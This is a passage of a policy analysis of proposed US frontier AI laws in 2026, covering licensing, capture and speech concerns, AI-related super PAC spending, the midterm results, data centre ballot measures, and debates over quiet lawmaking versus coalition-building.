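LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two committees for the FRONTIER Act: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action on AI before the election.

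Bills that Congress hasn't passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced. President Trump is another obstacle. In September he said the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which Rozen took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Protection for established companies

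The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A licence suits that purpose well. A $20 million application would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion development budget but 10 percent of a $200 million one. Officials who relied on the largest developers for expertise might also come to think that only companies like them could be safe. When Altman asked for licensing in 2023, many critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out.

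Start-up investors and the faction that Gage calls the Tech Right make this argument against strict rules. Left-wing critics of big technology companies also warn of capture, but they object to weak rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Gizmodo that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would give companies such as OpenAI and Google more power by requiring less oversight than some states already do. An amendment that satisfied one group could anger the other, since investors want fewer duties and Haworth wants more.

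The usual reply is to exempt small companies. According to the statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act does this by tying coverage to heavy spending on AI. That is true of the Act's audits, but its emergency orders can apply to any developer whose model passes the computing threshold, even one with no revenue. The orders are still less of a barrier to newcomers than a licence, because nobody has to apply or wait in a queue.

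Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This would protect small companies from a gradual expansion of the rules. But if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Governor Newsom raised a similar concern about smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047.

### Power over speech and technology

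Civil libertarians on both the left and the right distrust any rule that requires government permission to publish. American courts call such a rule a prior restraint and are more suspicious of it than of punishment after publication. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it abroad, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Courts have not settled whether an AI model's weights are speech.

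The Supreme Court set conditions for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to prove that the Constitution didn't protect a film, and had to go to court promptly or let the film be shown. Any ban before the court's decision had to be brief. The FRONTIER Act meets these conditions only in part. The secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing, but the developer has to bring the lawsuit and, except for constitutional claims, must wait for a final order, which may take 45 days. A judge would have reason to object to this procedure if they regarded a model as similar to a film, but would probably find it generous if they regarded a model as similar to a defective aircraft.

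One concern is that a commerce secretary could threaten to suspend the model of a company that had criticised the president. Even a weak case could keep the model off the market for weeks, which might be long enough to make the company back down. The bill provides some protection by requiring the secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final orders, with redactions. It also prevents any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

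In answers to questions about the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also said that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so the federal government wouldn't be "a single point of failure". Shared enforcement helps with audits and transparency, which the states could also enforce under the July bill, but not with emergency orders, which only the commerce secretary could issue.

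Concentrating the power also creates the opposite danger, that nobody will use it. Solender quotes a September post in which Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". A commerce secretary who answered to him might never issue an order, and the rule that protects companies from other officials would then keep those officials from stepping in. A licensing system reduces this danger because a model stays off the market until someone approves it, but a hostile or understaffed agency can block models by doing nothing.

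### Delay and competition with China

Opponents who worry about foreign rivals are mostly Republicans and people in the AI industry. Johnson has said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump's post claimed that China would do nothing to hold AI back. Critics of licensing often cite nuclear power as a warning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor had approved many reactors, but the commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The regulator was only part of the reason, since high costs and weak demand for electricity had already led many companies to cancel their plans.

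Not all Republicans accept the argument. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin called innovation and guardrails "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. A practical reason for this view is that security conditions in a licence would make it harder for a rival to steal the leading models.

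How long licensing delays a developer depends on what needs the licence. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months and each approval takes one month. If only releases need approval, the developer can train its next model while it waits. Customers get every model a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If each training run needs approval and the developer can't apply early, every cycle takes seven months, and after six models the developer is six months behind schedule. That would be enough to lose the lead to a rival that had been less than six months behind. The FRONTIER Act would delay only models subject to an order.

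Requiring a license for releases therefore answers this objection better than requiring one for training runs. But it does nothing about accidents during development, which alarmed Congress in September.

### Whether the word "licensing" costs support

Politicians in 2026 seem to think the word "licensing" is a liability. Trump's executive order in June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Risk Evaluation Act has a "prohibition on deployment" but mentions licensing only as one subject for later recommendations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes a Republican senator's plan for a "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders' call to ban superintelligence. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran have their own bill requiring a kill switch.

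An emergency order, a kill switch and a licence are different powers, so politicians who avoid the word "licensing" may also be avoiding the policy. A kill switch can stop a model that is already running, but it doesn't require anyone to get permission before starting one.

Polls suggest that people accept much of what licensing involves when a question describes it. In the University of Maryland survey, large majorities of both parties supported keeping programs that failed a test out of general use. This amounts to requiring a licence for release, though not for frontier models. The government-established "formal review process" in the AI Policy Institute's question had less Republican support, though still a majority.

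Taken literally, the idea that companies shouldn't build powerful AI until they can control it could stop frontier development altogether. It was still more popular with the institute's respondents than the less strict review process, perhaps because it doesn't mention the government. But somebody would have to decide whether a company could control its model, and if that decision were binding, it would amount to licensing. Republicans had also disliked the state office in SB 1047, so their support may depend more on who gives permission than on whether the law calls it a licence.

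A milder name would offer limited protection, because opponents can attack another part of the bill. A campaign group's poll on the June draft, reported by Gizmodo, asked voters in the two sponsors' districts about efforts "to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", or the local equivalent. Majorities opposed these efforts, 56 percent in Obernolte's district and 63 percent in Trahan's. The question described preemption in hostile terms and did not mention the audits.

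None of these polls shows how the word "licensing" itself affects support, because their questions also differ in who acts and what the rule requires. Researchers could test the word by describing the same rule to everyone: a developer must get a federal agency's permission before releasing a frontier model, and the agency can withdraw that permission. They would tell one randomly chosen group that the rule is called "licensing", tell another that it is called "safety approval", and give a third no name. Differences in support between the groups would show the effect of the name, and asking again after respondents see an opponent's advertisement would show whether the effect lasted.

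## The 2026 midterm elections: quiet lawmaking or a mass coalition

Congress had passed none of the frontier bills by the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that voters' opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People who want frontier rules had been arguing for months about whether to seek the public's attention or avoid it, and the election gave both sides some evidence.

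### What the spending totals count

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. By April, the network and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

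Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Published spending totals differ widely because they count different things. The largest, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much as the AI groups.

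| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| $250 million | Spending by all crypto and AI super PACs | White |
| $170 million | The crypto part of that spending | White |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on all sides, across 68 seats in Congress | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries only | Sledge |

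### Competitive races and safe seats

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races that had been decided by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of them, despite $74.7 million in spending. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. The AI money White lists in the nine defeats totals only about $7 million.

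AI groups spent money in nine of the 12 races:

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: about $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
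| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
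| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Won |

The South Carolina figure comes from Stan, and White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, while the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

The table gives little support for Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Guessing that every Republican would lose, without considering AI, would have been right eight times out of nine, and one of those eight losing candidates had Public First's support. Alex Bores, the candidate on whom Public First spent the most, had already lost his primary in June to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety.

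Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing a near-certain winner can earn gratitude, and it also improves a group's record. White illustrates this with Fairshake, the main crypto network, which said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An AI network could report a similarly high success rate without changing any results.

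### What the advertisements said

The best-known AI messages in the general election were about data centres. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about five points. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Texas Democrats made more specific promises. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a pause on new data centres until the legislature could restrict them.

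The industry's side had trouble finding a popular message. In the New York primary, Leading the Future's allies had attacked Bores over immigration. In Kansas, according to White, Alliance for a Better Future paid for a pro-AI advertisement claiming that left-wing politicians, such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would try to regulate the technology "for their benefit". The advertisement named politicians who wanted to regulate AI without explaining what their rules required. Opponents of the Common Core had used President Obama in the same way.

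These messages gave voters a view of AI companies or of politicians, the kind of information that leads to absorption. None of them described a test, a reporting deadline or a standard of liability.

### Forty of 41 ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided directly on data centres. In *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that voters went against them in 40 of 41 local measures. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026), who ran an online tracker of the measures, counted 47, of which 46 went against data centres. About 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes were for restriction.

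The result depended on what the measure asked:

| Subject of the measure | Number of measures | Average vote for restriction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether residents want data centres (advisory) | 10 | 81 |
| A specific project | 6 | 79 |
| A ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| A pause | 7 | 74 |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| A procedure, with no mention of data centres | 5 | 51 |

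The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required very large data centres to post a bond before seeking a tax break, and passed with 87 percent of the vote.

The procedural measures are the closest in form to rules for frontier models, and they did worst. The only restriction that lost was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. A frontier testing law also requires a review of something most people can't picture. But five measures in small places are weak evidence, and some voters may not have known that the measures would affect data centres, because the wording didn't mention them.

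### Bills, land and who gets a say

In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Far more called the cost of living (89 percent) and government corruption (90 percent) crucial or major. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took such answers about data centres at face value. Lundry disagrees, calling the midterms an election about the cost of living in which data centres were the part that voters could see.

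An experiment in an October survey by the polling company TrueDot.ai supports Lundry. The company asked a random half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Counting everyone in that half, 33 percent said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably have liked a low figure, but both halves answered the same pollster in the same week, so the 24-point gap must come from the wording or chance. The NBC question is more like the first version, so it probably overstates the influence of AI.

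People also opposed data centres for several reasons that have little to do with what AI models can do. The TrueDot respondents' top worry was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent, followed by AI harms and strain on the power grid, at 15 percent each, and water use, at 13 percent. "AI harms" could mean lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children or a model that escapes control, so probably fewer than 15 percent had frontier safety in mind. When TrueDot asked what had affected people's votes, 28 percent chose "politicians aren't listening" and 23 percent chose the data centres themselves.

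Some voters wanted AI development to continue but did not support a data centre near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which about 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules. Among all the MAGA supporters polled, 29 percent would support a data centre within ten miles of their home and 40 percent would oppose one.

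It is harder to say whether voters also separated frontier safety from their other worries. A survey could find out by asking the same people about a nearby data centre, their electricity bill, their job, technology companies and a testing rule described in the survey. If their answers on data centres predicted their support for testing even among people with similar views on the other topics, the testing rule would be starting to be absorbed into the wider debate about AI.

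### Why a Democratic year proves little about safety rules

The backlash against data centres probably helped Democrats. An exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave them a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community. But Republicans still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), so for most of them the issue didn't outweigh party loyalty.

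A vote for a candidate is also a vote for everything else the candidate stands for. Husted and Brown disagreed about much more than data centres, and voters were angry about prices, corruption and the war in Iran. Other wealthy donors did badly too. Gioino (2026) reports in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's pick lost in Texas, while the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

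Suppose that Democrats gained an average of six points on the previous election, and those who campaigned against data centres gained eight. Campaigning against data centres could then account for at most two points. Even that might be too much, because candidates choose their issues, and those who attacked data centres may have been running where voters were already angry about them.

A better test would randomly vary candidates' positions, as the Institute for Family Studies did for liability. The election did not provide such a test for evaluations, incident reporting, liability or licensing. A Democrat who won after promising to stop a data centre has no particular mandate to make companies report stolen model weights.

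### The case for working quietly

Salience is how much attention the public gives an issue and how much the issue affects their votes. Many campaigners for AI rules want more of it, but Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that more attention usually makes the outcome worse for rules that need precision.

In Leicht's account, once people start paying attention to some aspect of AI, they connect it with whatever already worries them. If job losses become the issue, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause, and support for AI rules will rise and fall with the economy. The public may also misjudge the risks, because layoffs are visible while the danger of a model helping someone make a biological weapon may stay invisible until that happens.

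Politicians then fit AI into their existing causes. Leicht's main example is Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, who took up AI safety as part of their long campaign against corporate power. He considers their joint bill incoherent and expects its fate to depend on what Americans think of democratic socialism. The safety advocates who encouraged them gained attention, but he thinks the resulting demand was cruder than they wanted.

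This matters most where a nearly right rule can do harm. Leicht thinks this is true of frontier safety because heavy-handed rules could lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He wants experts, companies and politicians of both parties to settle such rules before the public takes sides. Donors could help by encouraging candidates to talk about other issues.

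Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution if AI destroys many jobs. He also thinks public attention is good at stopping proposals. The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws ranged from Nashville artists to listeners of a right-wing podcast. Its members only had to agree that they disliked the moratorium, but they would have to agree on what they want before they could write a law.

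Other people who want to keep AI safety out of party politics suggest regular briefings for both parties and a confidential database where companies share reports of incidents. Some would also keep a polite distance from campaigners against algorithmic bias, because many Americans associate that cause with the left. That concern fits what happened in the states, where AI bills split the parties when debate turned to racial discrimination.

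The obvious objection to quiet lawmaking is that it leaves the public out, a concern that Leicht says keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives are allowed to try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the results. But voters can't easily judge a law they never hear about. The Common Core was also adopted quietly, and the agreement among experts and governors behind it fell apart once the public noticed.

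The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy tends to change in small steps while a small circle of officials and interest groups handles an issue, but can change suddenly and by a lot when the issue becomes a public fight. Both sides of this dispute can use that finding, because it favors caution if small steps would be enough to make frontier AI safe and starting a public fight if they wouldn't.

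### The case for a broad coalition

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are people outside the AI world) argues that quiet persuasion has already failed. For years, safety advocates talked mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers, while industry lobbyists and populist politicians gave the public their own accounts of AI.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the groups that organise will shape the law. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money, so they need allies with votes. Transformer cites polling that ranks existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI, which suggests it won't get onto the agenda by itself. In March, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people.

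Transformer describes a hypothetical family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants safety advocates to take up worries like these as "side roads" to the danger of extinction.

In *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), Jasmine Sun agrees with much of Leicht's description. She expects most people who fight over AI to care less about the technology than about causes they already had. But she thinks the backlash is coming whatever the experts do, so keeping the issue quiet is no longer an option. She thinks a peaceful outcome requires a "grand bargain" that answers the public's main fears about AI and shares out its gains.

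Against the coalition strategy, Leicht argues that a movement that takes up every cause will end up dropping existential risk, because other demands attract more people. Getting people to act is also harder than worrying them, as Battiston and colleagues found with their petitions.

A mass movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman after he said on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs, a remark he later said he regretted. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable violence against oil executives.

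### The case for a pro-AI majority

An article in City Journal, a conservative magazine, also argues that public opinion will decide what happens to AI, but its aim is to build support for the technology. It warns that public hostility will lead to moratoria, punitive taxes and licensing schemes. Its alternative is "diffusionism", a programme for putting AI into as many hands as possible, which it says will help small firms and less skilled workers most. In one study it cites, an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve 14 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced 34 percent more.

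City Journal builds its majority from groups identified by the polling firm Echelon Insights. Net favourability is the percentage with a favourable view of AI minus the percentage with an unfavourable one:

| Group | Share of voters (%) | Net favourability of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers | 13 | +84 |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17 | +56 |
| Center-Left Abundance | 12 | -6 |
| Passive Youth | 18 | Sceptical, no figure given |

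The first three groups make up 42 percent of voters. If everyone in them supported AI, a majority would need just under half of the Passive Youth as well. But a net score of +84 means that at most 92 percent of a group is favourable, and a score of -6 means at most 47 percent, so no more than 31 percent of all voters are AI supporters from these three groups. A majority is therefore much further away than the article suggests.

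A pro-AI majority would not necessarily oppose every safety rule. In California, AI enthusiasts who want regulation outnumber those who distrust regulation. Diffusionism conflicts directly with licensing, which can prevent people from using a model, but hardly at all with incident reporting.

### Which predictions the election tested

| Prediction | Who makes it | What the election showed |
|---|---|---|
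| A backlash is coming anyway | Sun | It came, mostly over data centres |
| Public anger can beat the industry's money | Coalition supporters | Leading the Future lost its biggest bet, but most Republicans in close races lost too |
| Everyday concerns will bring frontier safety onto the agenda | Coalition supporters | No evidence either way |
| AI politics will follow wider moods | Leicht | Supported. Electricity bills mattered more than AI harms |
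| Attention brings cruder demands | Leicht | Partly supported. Bans and pauses did better than procedures |
| Attention fixes the parties in opposing camps | Supporters of quiet lawmaking | Mixed. Most Republicans opposed local data centres, but Democrats gained from the issue |
| A pro-AI majority is within reach | City Journal | Data centres, which it calls the hardest immediate test, lost nearly everywhere |

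Leicht's predictions about how voters would behave were the most accurate. But a ban on data centres isn't necessarily crude, because it does exactly what residents want if they object to having one next to the school. These votes can't show that the public would demand an equally blunt rule for frontier models.

The election didn't test whether quiet lawmaking works, and the earlier evidence is discouraging. The Senate's bipartisan talks stalled in September without a published text. California and New York passed reporting laws with little public attention, but both states had dropped the stronger parts. Quiet negotiation can produce a law, but companies follow it more closely than voters do.

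The parties may yet divide over AI. In a September poll, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that Democrats accounted for much of the rise. If opposition to AI becomes part of being a Democrat, Republican support for testing could fall even with no change to the tests.

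### What partners ask in return

Allies rarely support someone else's cause for nothing, and some requests would cost frontier safety more than others.

People fighting data centres want lower bills, less pollution and a say over local land. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organisers have waged this fight for years, so they may not welcome newcomers who treat it as a side issue. They could ask safety groups to support a moratorium. A moratorium might slow AI development, but it wouldn't require developers to test their models, and Sun's friends in the industry say it would just move construction abroad. Supporting one would also make safety groups less welcome to the MAGA supporters who want AI development to continue.

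Unions might ask for limits on replacing workers, and parents' groups for age limits or a right to sue. A right to sue fits well with frontier safety, because one liability law can cover both a harmed child and a hacked business. Limits on automation have less in common with frontier safety and would turn more employers against the bill.

Critics of big technology companies could make the more awkward request that safety groups stop taking Anthropic's money. Public First would then lose much of its funding, but it would no longer be associated with a company it wants to regulate.

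Quiet lawmaking also requires concessions, because negotiators need partners. In the FRONTIER Act, Democrats accepted limits on state AI laws in exchange for audits. Industry groups can ask for higher thresholds, longer deadlines or confidential reports, and the public is unlikely to notice. These concessions change what the safety rule does, whereas a promise to support a data centre moratorium can change who is willing to vote for the rule without changing its text.
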